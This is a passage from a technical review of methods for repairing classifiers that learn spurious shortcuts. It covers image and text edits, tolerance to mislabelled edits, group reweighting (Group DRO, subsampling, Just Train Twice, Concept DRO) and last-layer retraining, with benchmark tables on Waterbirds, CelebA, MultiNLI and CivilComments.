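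The repair must also have introduced many new errors. ResNet-50 was wrong on 23.7% of the 20,000 images in a separate test set. Correcting 27.2% of such errors without causing new ones would have raised accuracy by 6.4 points, but it rose by only 0.4, from 76.3% to 76.7%. Unless errors in the test set were much harder to correct than the held-out ones, the new last layer misclassified about 1,200 images that the original model had classified correctly. Chegini and Feizi do not count these regressions.

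The study tested whether the generated images transfer between networks, which few repair studies do. Training ResNet-50 on images based on ResNet-18's errors corrected 21.1% of ResNet-50's held-out errors, about three quarters of the share corrected by images based on its own errors. Networks of the same family tend to fail on the same pictures, so an owner of several related models may be able to reuse one set of repair data.

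*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from real training photographs instead of a text prompt. In one task, a network decides whether the person in a celebrity portrait is wearing lipstick. Xu and colleagues look for attributes that appear in under 5% of the validation images and on which accuracy is at least one percentage point below average. For a ResNet-18, these included red hair, brown skin and a sad expression. A generator then redraws training photographs with those attributes, guided by the outlines of the originals, and each new image keeps the old label. Another model checks that the new attribute is present and that the label is still correct. About 70% to 80% of the images pass.

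| Images added to the 80,000 originals | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 90.68% | 90.68% | 90.68% |
| Generated from a text prompt, no filter | 90.93% | 90.87% | 90.76% |
| Generated from a text prompt, filtered | 91.15% | 90.73% | 91.35% |
| Redrawn from real photographs, no filter | 91.35% | 91.32% | 91.54% |
| Redrawn from real photographs, filtered | 91.69% | 91.38% | 91.71% |

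Using ten times as many images brought no further gain. Starting from a real photograph helped more than filtering, perhaps because the redrawn image keeps more of what the network has to ignore. The differences are small, though. For example, the filter's benefit at 5,000 images, shown in the last two rows, amounts to 12 of the 20,000 validation images.

Xu and colleagues argue from a second task, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, that the gains are specific to the failures they targeted. Adding 100 images with pink objects and fabric textures raised a ResNet's accuracy from 71.81% to 74.08%. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on pink objects and 9.8 points on fabric textures, but did not change on images with a rocky background.

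The validation set has 2,600 images, so the overall gain was 59 more correct images. The percentages for pink objects are consistent with five more correct out of 103. For fabric, they are consistent with four more out of 41, or at most 12 out of 123 if the group is as large as the 5% limit allows. At least 42 of the 59 additional correct images were therefore in neither group. Some of the improvement may come from general effects of extra data, and some from random variation between training runs.

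The design also favours the repair, because Xu and colleagues chose attributes with low accuracy on the validation images and then measured the repair on the same images. Attributes that had scored badly by chance would tend to improve anyway. Their control gives stronger evidence. It used a CLIP classifier that did badly on yellow hair but not on red hair, although both were rare. Adding yellow-haired portraits raised accuracy on yellow hair by 5.1 points, while adding red-haired ones lowered accuracy on red hair by 0.8 points. This suggests that finding out what the model gets wrong works better than generating images of everything rare.

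### The dispute over edited text

For text, researchers have mostly made the opposite edit, changing the label and leaving the suspect feature in place. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked people to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, changing as little as possible. An unedited word such as "horror" then occurs equally often with both labels in the combined original and revised reviews, so it can no longer serve as a shortcut. The editors don't need to know which words were shortcuts, because everything they leave unedited loses its link to the label.

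Kaushik and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the original reviews did badly on the revised ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both did almost as well on each kind as classifiers trained only on that kind, and depended less on words for the film's genre. The researchers found a similar pattern in natural language inference, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

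This is good evidence that the edited data change what a model learns, but weaker evidence that the repair generalizes, because the revised reviews in the test set came from the same editing process as those in the training set.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested the method on inference data from other sources. An edited example takes an annotator about as much effort as a new one, so they compared the edited dataset with an unedited dataset of similar size. The models trained on edited data generalised no better, and did worse on some test sets designed to be difficult.

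Joshi and He (2022) offered an explanation for both results. People who have to reverse a label with few changes tend to make the same few kinds of change. Suppose the first sentence says that a man is asleep on a bench and the second says that he is resting. Most editors will make the second sentence false by inserting "not", which is quicker than changing it to say that he is running. The model then correctly learns that "not" matters. But the edited data contain many pairs in which the relation between "asleep" and "resting" is the same and the label differs, so the meaning of the verbs appears uninformative.

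Suppose the toy model has a second core feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and every example has an edited twin with the opposite label and the same value of that feature. Across the originals and their twins, the feature agrees with the label exactly half the time, so its weight falls from 2.2 to zero. The model stops using this core feature for the same reason it stops using a shortcut: the edits leave both unchanged while flipping the label. Joshi and He also found that edited data can strengthen shortcuts already present. For example, if people insert "not" to create contradictions, the word becomes a better predictor of the label.

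So both sides of the dispute can be right. Edited text helps when the edits cover most of the features that determine the label and the test data depend on the same features. The results against it concern edits that people make under ordinary instructions, and are weaker evidence about deliberately varied edits.

A recent experiment by Alavi supports the same conclusion, although its edits keep the label and change the wording. Alavi trained inference models with 12 families of automatic rewrites and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that treat sentences with the same words as having the same meaning. Training equally on all 12 families raised accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%, while three methods for choosing the most useful families reached only 62.3% to 62.8%. Even the best result was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

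Image edits can also remove too much. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), Irena Gao and several co-authors studied photos of wild animals taken by cameras at fixed sites. A model can recognise a site by its trees and rocks and learn which species appear there, which doesn't help at a new site. But the background also shows the habitat, which is useful everywhere. Replacing each background with any other removes both kinds of information, so the team pasted each animal only onto backgrounds where its species could plausibly occur. This varies the site while preserving the habitat. In their analysis of a linear model, varying only the misleading features worked better at new sites than varying everything or varying nothing relevant, and their experiments on three real datasets supported this.

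### How many bad edits a repair can survive

A false accept adds a wrongly labelled example to the training data. If an editor replaces a gull with a woodpecker while changing the background, and the validator passes the image with the label "waterbird", training on that image teaches the model to rely less on the bird. Alavi derives a formula for how many such errors a repair can tolerate. The formula comes from a recent single-author preprint and holds for a simplified linear model with independent features, so it is more useful for showing which factors matter than for calculating an exact limit.

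Let p be the probability that the core feature agrees with the label in clean data, and let δ be the share of training examples that are false accepts. Each false accept reverses the core feature and keeps the label. The core feature now agrees with the label with probability

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ = p − δ(2p − 1).

The repaired model gives no weight to shortcuts that the edits vary at random. It still uses the uncovered ones. In the worst group, all of these point to the wrong label, so the model is right only if the core feature outweighs them together. Their combined weight is R_U, the sum of their log-odds. Let σ be the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. The model gets the worst group right as long as p − δ(2p − 1) is greater than σ(R_U). Solving for δ gives the tolerance:

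δ\* = (p − σ(R_U)) / (2p − 1).

The quantity σ(R_U) is the probability that the uncovered shortcuts are right when they all agree. The table uses p = 0.95.

| Shortcuts that the edits do not cover | σ(R_U) | Tolerance δ\* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% |
| One that agrees with the label 70% of the time | 0.70 | 27.8% |
| One that agrees 90% of the time | 0.90 | 5.6% |
| Two that agree 80% of the time | 0.94 | 1.0% |
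| Two that agree 90% of the time | 0.99 | None |

When the edits cover every shortcut, the model can use only the core feature, and it does so until half of the examples are wrong. If the edits miss one strong shortcut, this tolerance falls to about one wrong example in 18. In the last row the tolerance is below zero, so the repair fails on the worst group even if every edit is perfect.

Alavi tested the prediction on Waterbirds pictures with a watermark as a second shortcut. The background matched the bird 95% of the time and the watermark 90% of the time. The edits targeted only the background. To create false accepts, Alavi pasted in a bird of the other class and kept the label. Without false accepts, the repair raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. With 5% false accepts, accuracy fell slightly to 63.4%. On photographs with the bird swapped, the model repaired with false accepts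 classified only 18% by the bird, compared with 90% after the repair without false accepts.

That collapse came sooner than the formula had predicted. Before running the experiment, Alavi had calculated a tolerance of 10% for this case and 50% for the case where the edits covered both shortcuts. Alavi then noticed that the formula assumes equally common classes, while only 21% of the pictures showed waterbirds. A model trained on unbalanced data leans towards the common class, and the core feature has to overcome that bias too. Adding the log-odds of the class imbalance to R_U gives tolerances of 3% and 21%, which fit the points where accuracy broke down. Alavi made the correction after seeing the result, so the fit is weaker evidence for it than a successful prediction would have been. A test on a dataset with a different imbalance would show whether the correction holds.

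Bad edits do more harm when a network is trained until it fits every example. Suppose that every waterbird photograph in the training data has a watermark and no landbird photograph does. A bad edit then puts a landbird into a watermarked photograph but keeps the label "waterbird", and the edit is wrongly accepted into the training data (a false accept). A network that fits this example learns to classify landbirds with watermarks as waterbirds. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, a single false accept reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Either adding one genuine photograph that contradicts the watermark pattern or penalizing large weights would have prevented the fall to zero. In the bird experiment with 5% false accepts, fitting every example lowered worst-group accuracy from 63.4% to 47.2%.

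The threshold may be less sharp in other networks. On cat and dog photographs with all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy fell gradually, from 73.3% with no false accepts to 54.7% with 30% false accepts.

Auditing accepted edits limits the damage, but how much depends on the size of the audit. If 50 checked edits include no false accepts, the false-accept rate could still be as high as 5.8%. That is just above the 5.6% tolerance in the table and almost twice the 3% that the bird experiment could tolerate. Ruling out a 3% rate takes 99 checked edits with no false accepts. Alavi's procedure rejects a type of edit only when the upper limit exceeds 15%, so it catches only gross mistakes, such as the swapped birds.

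Generators often make gross mistakes. When Alavi gave instructions to a model that edits whole images, it redrew the bird or car itself in 75% to 81% of the edits. A vision-language model checked that the object was unchanged, but 39% to 81% of the edits it accepted, depending on the dataset, had altered the object. Alavi then used another model to mark the object and let the generator repaint only the rest. With this change, only one of 6,922 accepted test edits altered a bird or car. This protection works only when the core feature and the shortcut occupy different parts of the picture.

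A validator is even less reliable when the editor is trained to satisfy it. When CLIP replaced an error-free validator, Alavi's image-editing network learned to paint a striped pattern over 70% to 99% of each cat or dog photograph, and CLIP accepted about three quarters of the results. Retraining on them did not improve worst-group accuracy.

### Edits that leave the shortcut in place

Protecting the object does not ensure that the background changes. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background. The instructions explain only part of this, because a trial with explicit instructions to swap the background had the same weakness. On Waterbirds, the validator marked 92.5% of the edits as carried out, but a detector trained to recognise backgrounds found the intended one in only 53% of the accepted edits.

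An edit that changes nothing is less harmful than a false accept because the image still matches its label, but it leaves the shortcut in the data. In the toy model, reversing the background in 43% of the images would cut the background's weight from 2.9 to 0.25, while reversing it in only 14% would leave a weight of 1.5. The repair would then look complete in a count of accepted edits, even though about half of the shortcut's influence remained.

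Alavi's worst-group results show how much performance drops when generated edits replace exact ones. Exact edits are made by a program that is given the locations of the bird and the background in the picture, while generated edits come from an image generator that is prevented from changing the object.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with a watermark | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% |
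| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |
| Spawrious, one landscape per breed | 55.1% | 73.2% | Not available |
| Spawrious, several landscapes per breed | 34.1% | 46.5% | Not available |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 42.8% | Not available |

Generated edits helped on five of the six benchmarks but fell 13 to 22 points short of exact edits wherever exact edits were possible. Some of the gap arose because none of the three editors that Alavi tried could reliably add or remove a watermark. Generating the data for these small benchmarks took 2 to 14 hours of graphics-processor time per dataset, while most of the retraining runs took a few minutes.

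On CelebA, where gender is the shortcut for hair colour, the method failed. In two of three runs, the audit rejected every type of edit that had passed the relevance test, so the procedure returned the original model. In the third run, it kept "beard", a stand-in for gender, and an irrelevant edit about sports stadiums. Refitting the last layer on those edits lowered worst-group accuracy to 35.0%. The same refit without edits reached 43.5%, so the edits caused the drop. Alavi suspects, but has not tested, that repainting a beard also disturbs the nearby hair, which the model needs to classify.

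## Giving more weight to the groups a model gets wrong

Generating new photographs takes computing time, and a bad edit can leave a photograph with the wrong label. The model's owner can instead keep the existing training set and change how much each example counts. Most versions of this repair require someone to identify the shortcut and label the examples by group, but they don't need an image editor.

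### Upweighting, subsampling and Group DRO

Fixed upweighting gives every group the same total influence on the loss. The smallest of the four Waterbirds groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. Giving this group a quarter of the total weight means counting each of its images 4,795 / (4 × 56) = 21.4 times as much as in ordinary training. The other groups' weights are calculated the same way.

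| Group | Training images | Weight per image (ordinary training = 1) | Images kept by subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 56 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.1 | 56 |

With these weights, the background no longer predicts the label. Sagawa and colleagues got the same effect by drawing images from each group with equal probability.

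Subsampling balances the groups by discarding images. It keeps all 56 images of waterbirds on land and a random 56 from each of the other groups, then trains the model as usual on those 224 images, which are about 5% of the data.

Group DRO adjusts the weights during training. Each group g has a weight q, and the weights add up to 1. Every step has four parts:

1. Measure the current loss ℓ of each group on a small batch of images.
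2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η ℓ), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the network's parameters to reduce the weighted loss, Σ q ℓ.

Here is one update with invented losses, equal starting weights and η = 1.

| Group | Loss | Weight before | exp(loss) | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.12 |
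| Landbirds on water | 0.80 | 0.25 | 2.23 | 0.25 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.50 | 0.25 | 4.48 | 0.50 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.14 |

The network then takes its step on a weighted loss of 0.98, about three quarters of which comes from waterbirds on land. A step size of η = 1 is large. With η = 0.1, a value used in later experiments, the same losses would raise that group's weight only from 25% to 27%. But the multiplications accumulate, so a group whose loss stays high for many steps ends up with most of the weight.

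Group DRO can therefore account for some groups being harder to learn than others, which equal weights cannot. Sometimes no fixed weights lead to the model with the lowest worst-group loss. Suppose a model has three possible settings. The first has a loss of 0 on group A and 1 on group B, the second has the reverse, and the third has 0.6 on both. The third has the lowest worst-group loss, but minimising a weighted average never selects it, because for any weights one of the first two has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar example, and prove that suitable fixed weights do exist when the loss is convex, which it is not for deep networks.

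In their experiments, upweighting came close to Group DRO in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and on the CelebA portraits (83.3% against 88.9%). It did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset where the shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which is common in contradictions. Worst-group accuracy there was 64.8% with upweighting, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with Group DRO.

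### Why the weights lose their effect in large networks

A network large enough to fit every training example can reach a low loss under any set of weights by memorising the rare group. If the loss on every image is close to zero, so are the average loss, the weighted loss and the worst group's loss, and none of the methods has anything left to correct.

With the logistic loss, the effect of the weights fades as margins grow. When a model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin m, the loss is close to exp(−m). Multiplying it by 21.4 gives exp(−(m − 3.1)), because the natural logarithm of 21.4 is 3.1, so the weight acts like a reduction of 3.1 in the margin. That is a lot early in training, when margins may be 1 or 2. But once a network classifies everything correctly, it can reduce its loss further only by widening its margins, and at a margin of 30 the weight hardly matters. Without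 regularisation, training a linear model tends towards the classifier with the widest possible margin, which is exactly the same whatever positive weights the examples have.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights had a large effect early in the training of standard neural networks across several tasks, but after enough training most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 gave the same result as no weights. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of why the effect fades.

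Sagawa and colleagues ran into the same problem with Group DRO. They tried two remedies, a much stronger L2 penalty and early stopping after a single pass through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Regularisation | Ordinary training, training images | Ordinary training, test images | Group DRO, training images | Group DRO, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
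| Strong L2 penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation by itself makes ordinary training far worse for the rare group. The network can no longer fit every training image, and ordinary training sacrifices accuracy on the images that affect the average least, while Group DRO sacrifices it on other images. On CelebA with standard settings, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group, and the strong penalty raised Group DRO to 86.7%. Group DRO's advantage does not always disappear under standard regularisation, since it still gained 17 points on Waterbirds (first row).

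Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test images. With the strong penalty, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group. With C = 2, the value that did best on validation data, this adds 0.27 to the smallest group's loss and 0.03 to the largest's. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and mean accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

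Subsampling is much less prone to fading because it removes examples. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that it gave low error on small groups in large networks where upweighting failed. The paper attributes the difference to a tendency of such networks to learn solutions that memorise fewer examples. On the full Waterbirds data, a network that uses the background has to memorise only the 240 images (5%) where the background doesn't match the bird. After subsampling, 112 of the 224 images are mismatched, so using the background no longer reduces memorisation. Another reason may be that a large group contains more extreme examples, which can pull the decision boundary. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing by discarding data lowers worst-group error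 for a maximum-margin classifier when such extremes are common.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured how much each method depends on regularisation. When they allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets, fell by 12 points for upweighting, 10.3 for Group DRO and 1.5 for subsampling.

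They also point out that upweighting with early stopping works partly like subsampling. Their best upweighted run on Waterbirds stopped after three passes. If a pass is 4,795 draws, the program drew about 3,600 images from each group. It drew each waterbird on land about 64 times, while more than a third of the landbirds on land were never drawn.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

Labelling the background of every training image is expensive, so several methods try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice does this using the model's own errors. It trains a first network in the ordinary way but stops early, before the network can memorise the exceptions. It then adds several copies of each training image that this network got wrong and trains a second network on the enlarged set.

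On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of its errors. Going by the figures in *Just Train Twice*, more than half of the errors were waterbirds on water, where the background points to the right label. The paper suggests that the cause is the rarity of waterbirds in general, which are 23% of the training set. Repeating the images of waterbirds on water helped, since leaving them out lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups in the error set matters far more than the particular images.

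Other methods also start from an ordinary network. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the final one and gives more weight to the images that are hard for the biased one. GEORGE clusters the images of each class by their features and treats the clusters as groups. GEORGE works when the shortcut is simple, such as the colour of a digit, but less well on photographs.

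Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, ask the owner for example images of the shortcut. Their method, Concept DRO, starts with about 50 generated pictures of water scenes and 50 of land scenes, none of which need contain a bird. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets using the features of an ordinarily trained network, which gives a direction in feature space from water to land. The method scores every training and validation image by how closely its features align with that direction, and sorts the scores into two clusters. It then runs Group DRO on groups defined by each image's cluster, which indicates the background, and its existing bird label.

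Concept DRO reached 88.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, close to the 89.9% and 88.9% that Group DRO reached with true group labels in the same comparison. However, its Waterbirds prompts relied on knowing which scenes were used to build the dataset (bamboo trees, broadleaf trees, ocean and lake). With the vague prompts "a photo of a water background" and "a photo of a land background", worst-group accuracy was 53.1%, worse than the 62.6% from ordinary training. An owner without any group labels might not notice this failure, because the validation groups come from the same faulty pictures generated from the prompts.

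Group information matters for choosing settings as well as for training. All these methods have settings, such as the strength of the L2 penalty and the number of passes, and the best values depend on whether the owner wants high average or high worst-group accuracy. *Just Train Twice* reports that its method scored 86.7% on the worst Waterbirds group with settings chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, but 62.5% with settings chosen by average accuracy. On CelebA the figures were 81.1% and 40.6%.

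| Method | Group information for training | Group information for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Upweighting, subsampling, Group DRO | Labels on every training image | Labels on the validation set |
| Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure | None | Labels on the validation set |
| Concept DRO | About 100 pictures of the shortcut | The same pictures |
| GEORGE | None | None |

The validation set can be fairly small. Just Train Twice kept its accuracy on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation images, or 119, but its accuracy fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. The smaller set would contain about seven waterbirds on land, so one image would change that group's accuracy by about 15 points.

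### Results on four datasets

*Just Train Twice* compares three of the methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or not, and the shortcut is any mention of a demographic group. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then mean accuracy. The subsampling results come from Idrissi and colleagues, who report only worst-group accuracy.

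| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% / 97.3% | 86.7% / 93.3% | 89.1% / not reported | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.2% / 95.6% | 81.1% / 88.0% | 85.6% / not reported | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% / 82.4% | 72.6% / 78.6% | 68.9% / not reported | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% / 92.6% | 69.3% / 91.1% | 71.8% / not reported | 69.9% / 88.9% |

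Wherever mean accuracy was reported, every method lost some of it compared with ordinary training. On Waterbirds, Group DRO raises the error rate from 2.7% to 6.5% on data with the same group proportions as the training set. Some loss is expected because the shortcut is useful evidence on such data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for regression that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data like the training data. The repaired model is better only if future photographs will contain a larger share of gulls in forests than the training set did, or if errors on those gulls are especially serious.

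The subsampling column is not strictly comparable with the others, because Idrissi and colleagues tuned every method more thoroughly. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated each combination five times. Their own comparison of worst-group accuracy gave quite different results.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
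| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Upweighting by class | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Upweighting by group | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling by group | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

In *Just Train Twice*, the method gains an average of 16 points in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training, but in tests by Idrissi and colleagues it gains 0.6. Most of the difference is in ordinary training, which reaches 79.7% on CelebA in their tests instead of 47.2%. The most likely explanation is that they searched more widely for settings, using group labels in the validation set. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, every method lost between 10 and 24 points. A good part of the benefit credited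 to reweighting methods may therefore come from tuning on the right groups. A fair test of a new method has to give ordinary training the same search.

Group DRO has the best average across the four datasets only because of MultiNLI. On the other three, subsampling averages 82.2% and Group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling also took 5 minutes per pass through the data, while Group DRO took 39. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first.

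MultiNLI differs from the others because only 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so the model has to learn a great deal besides the shortcut. Subsampling to equal groups leaves only about 9,000 of its 206,000 examples. On Waterbirds, by contrast, a network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, needs only 224 pictures to reach 89%. This suggests that the benchmark is easy once the shortcut is gone.

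*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made a broader comparison of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, using over 10,000 trained models. It found that the algorithms improved accuracy on small groups only for certain kinds of shift between training and test data, and that raising worst-group accuracy made other important measures worse.

They also found that choosing settings by accuracy on the model's worst class worked surprisingly well, and this needs only the ordinary labels. The rule may look better on Waterbirds than it would on other datasets, because half the waterbirds in the Waterbirds validation set are on land. The ordinary network in *Just Train Twice* scored 96.3% on waterbirds on water and 72.6% on waterbirds on land, so it would score about 84% on waterbirds in a balanced set. In a set with the training proportions it would score 95%,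 and the failure would barely show.

### The effect of class imbalance

Three of the four datasets also have unequal classes. Waterbirds make up 23% of one training set, blond people 15% of another and toxic comments 11% of a third. An ordinary model tends to predict the common class, which lowers its accuracy on groups that are in the rare class and for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Correcting the class balance alone can help. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, upweighting by class beat Just Train Twice on average without using group labels in training.

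Discarding examples to equalise the classes worked badly. It averaged 69.6%, less than ordinary training, and only 51.2% on CivilComments. On Waterbirds it would keep all 1,113 waterbirds and a random 1,113 landbirds. The background would still match the bird in 95% of the images, so the shortcut would be as strong as before, and only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water would remain to counter it.

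The alternatives can also fail. In *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, a master's thesis that uses the same four datasets, Zhang (2025) reports that balancing classes by repeating or upweighting examples often makes worst-group accuracy collapse on imbalanced data. Discarding examples can remove ones that the rare groups need. Zhang's remedy, mixture balancing, discards some of the common class and repeats some of the rare one, and consistently improved worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues saw no such collapse when upweighting by class, possibly because they used group labels to choose when to stop training. Their result without strong regularisation was 6.5 points lower. An owner who has to balance classes without group labels would do well to try mixture balancing.

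### Groups with few or no examples

Reweighting can repair a failure only if it falls on groups that someone has identified and that have examples in the training set. The identification can be approximate. Sagawa and colleagues ran Group DRO on CelebA using lipstick as a proxy for gender and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct attribute and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty.

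A lack of examples is harder to overcome. Each additional shortcut doubles the number of groups, and most of the new groups are tiny. Alavi's cat and dog data has 4,000 training images per class and four shortcuts that each agree with the label 95% of the time. If the shortcuts vary independently, the expected group sizes are as follows:

| Shortcuts that disagree with the label | Groups per class | Expected images in each group |
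|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,258 |
| 1 | 4 | 171 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.03 |

The ten groups in the last two rows, counting both classes, together contain about four of the 8,000 images. Reweighting cannot help a group with no images. A group with one image would need a weight of 250 to match the others, and a network can fit that image by memorising it.

An owner should therefore count the images in each combination of label and suspected shortcuts before choosing this repair. If a combination has no images or almost none, the repair needs new or edited ones.

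## Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO and the other reweighting methods retrain the whole network, usually several times to find good settings. If the network already represents the bird but gives it too little weight (a readout failure), its owner can refit only the last layer, which takes minutes. Kirichenko and colleagues call this deep feature reweighting. It still needs images from every group, but a few hundred can be enough.

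### The recipe

1. Train the network on all the training data in the ordinary way, or take a model that already exists.
2. Record the features of a held-out set of images with group labels, as for a linear probe. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 per image. Rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Balance the groups by keeping every image of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group. On the Waterbirds validation set, this leaves 4 × 133 = 532 images.
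4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the features, with an L1 penalty. This penalty grows with the absolute size of the weights and drives many of them to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random samples and average the ten sets of weights. The average replaces the old last layer.

The only setting to choose is the strength of the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the regression on half of the held-out images, picked the strength that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on all the held-out images.

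The penalty matters because 532 images are too few to determine 2,048 weights. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. Averaging helps because each balanced sample leaves out most images from the common groups. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 85% with one regression and 88.6% with the average of three.

A last layer with only two features illustrates the refit. The bird feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. The old layer gives the bird feature a weight of 1.0 and the background feature a weight of 1.5, and predicts "waterbird" when the weighted sum is positive. In the balanced data, the background matches the bird only half the time, so it is of little use for prediction. The refit might therefore give the bird feature a weight of 1.0 and the background feature a weight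 of 0.1.

| Image | Score with weights 1.0 and 1.5 | Score with weights 1.0 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.5 (wrong) | 0.9 |
| Landbird on land | −2.5 | −1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 0.5 (wrong) | −0.9 |

The features are the same in both columns. The network still detects the water as strongly as before, but the water now hardly affects the answer. Relying less on the water also causes some regressions. If a blurred gull over the sea has a bird feature of −0.2, the old layer scores it 1.3 and classifies it correctly, but the new layer scores it −0.1 and misclassifies it.

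### Why held-out images work better

The owner could retrain the last layer on balanced training images instead of a held-out set, but this worked less well when Kirichenko and colleagues tried it. A network that has fitted its 56 training images of waterbirds on land produces different features for them than for new images of waterbirds on land. A last layer fitted to the training features therefore receives unfamiliar features as input at test time.

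To check this explanation, they removed the rare groups from the training data, trained the network, and then refit the last layer using the removed images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Images used to refit the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Balanced training images | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
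| Balanced training images, with the rare groups new to the network | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Balanced held-out images | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Retraining the last layer worked better when the network had not previously trained on the rare images, on every dataset except Waterbirds, where the results were level. On CelebA, for example, a network first trained without any images of blond men performed better after retraining than one first trained with them.

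The results with held-out data are close to those of Group DRO (91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%), even though the refit needs group labels only for the held-out set. The refit lowered mean accuracy by 3.9 points on Waterbirds and 4.9 on CivilComments, but only 0.7 on MultiNLI.

Unlike Group DRO, the method depends little on how the original network was trained. With one choice of settings, the ordinary Waterbirds network scored 24.1% on the worst group, and refitting its last layer raised that to 88.0%.

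In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that refitting the last layer on held-out data helped somewhat even when that data was as skewed as the training set, and called this a "free lunch". In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected that the reason was neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class cluster tightly around the class average. The common groups dominate that average, so the last layer would learn a biased boundary, and held-out images, whose features do not cluster this way, would correct it. But they found no collapse on the four benchmarks within the usual length of training.

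Group balance explained the results better. Refitting did not beat ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when its groups were better balanced. The seemingly free gain came from steps such as balancing the classes, which also evens out the groups to some extent.

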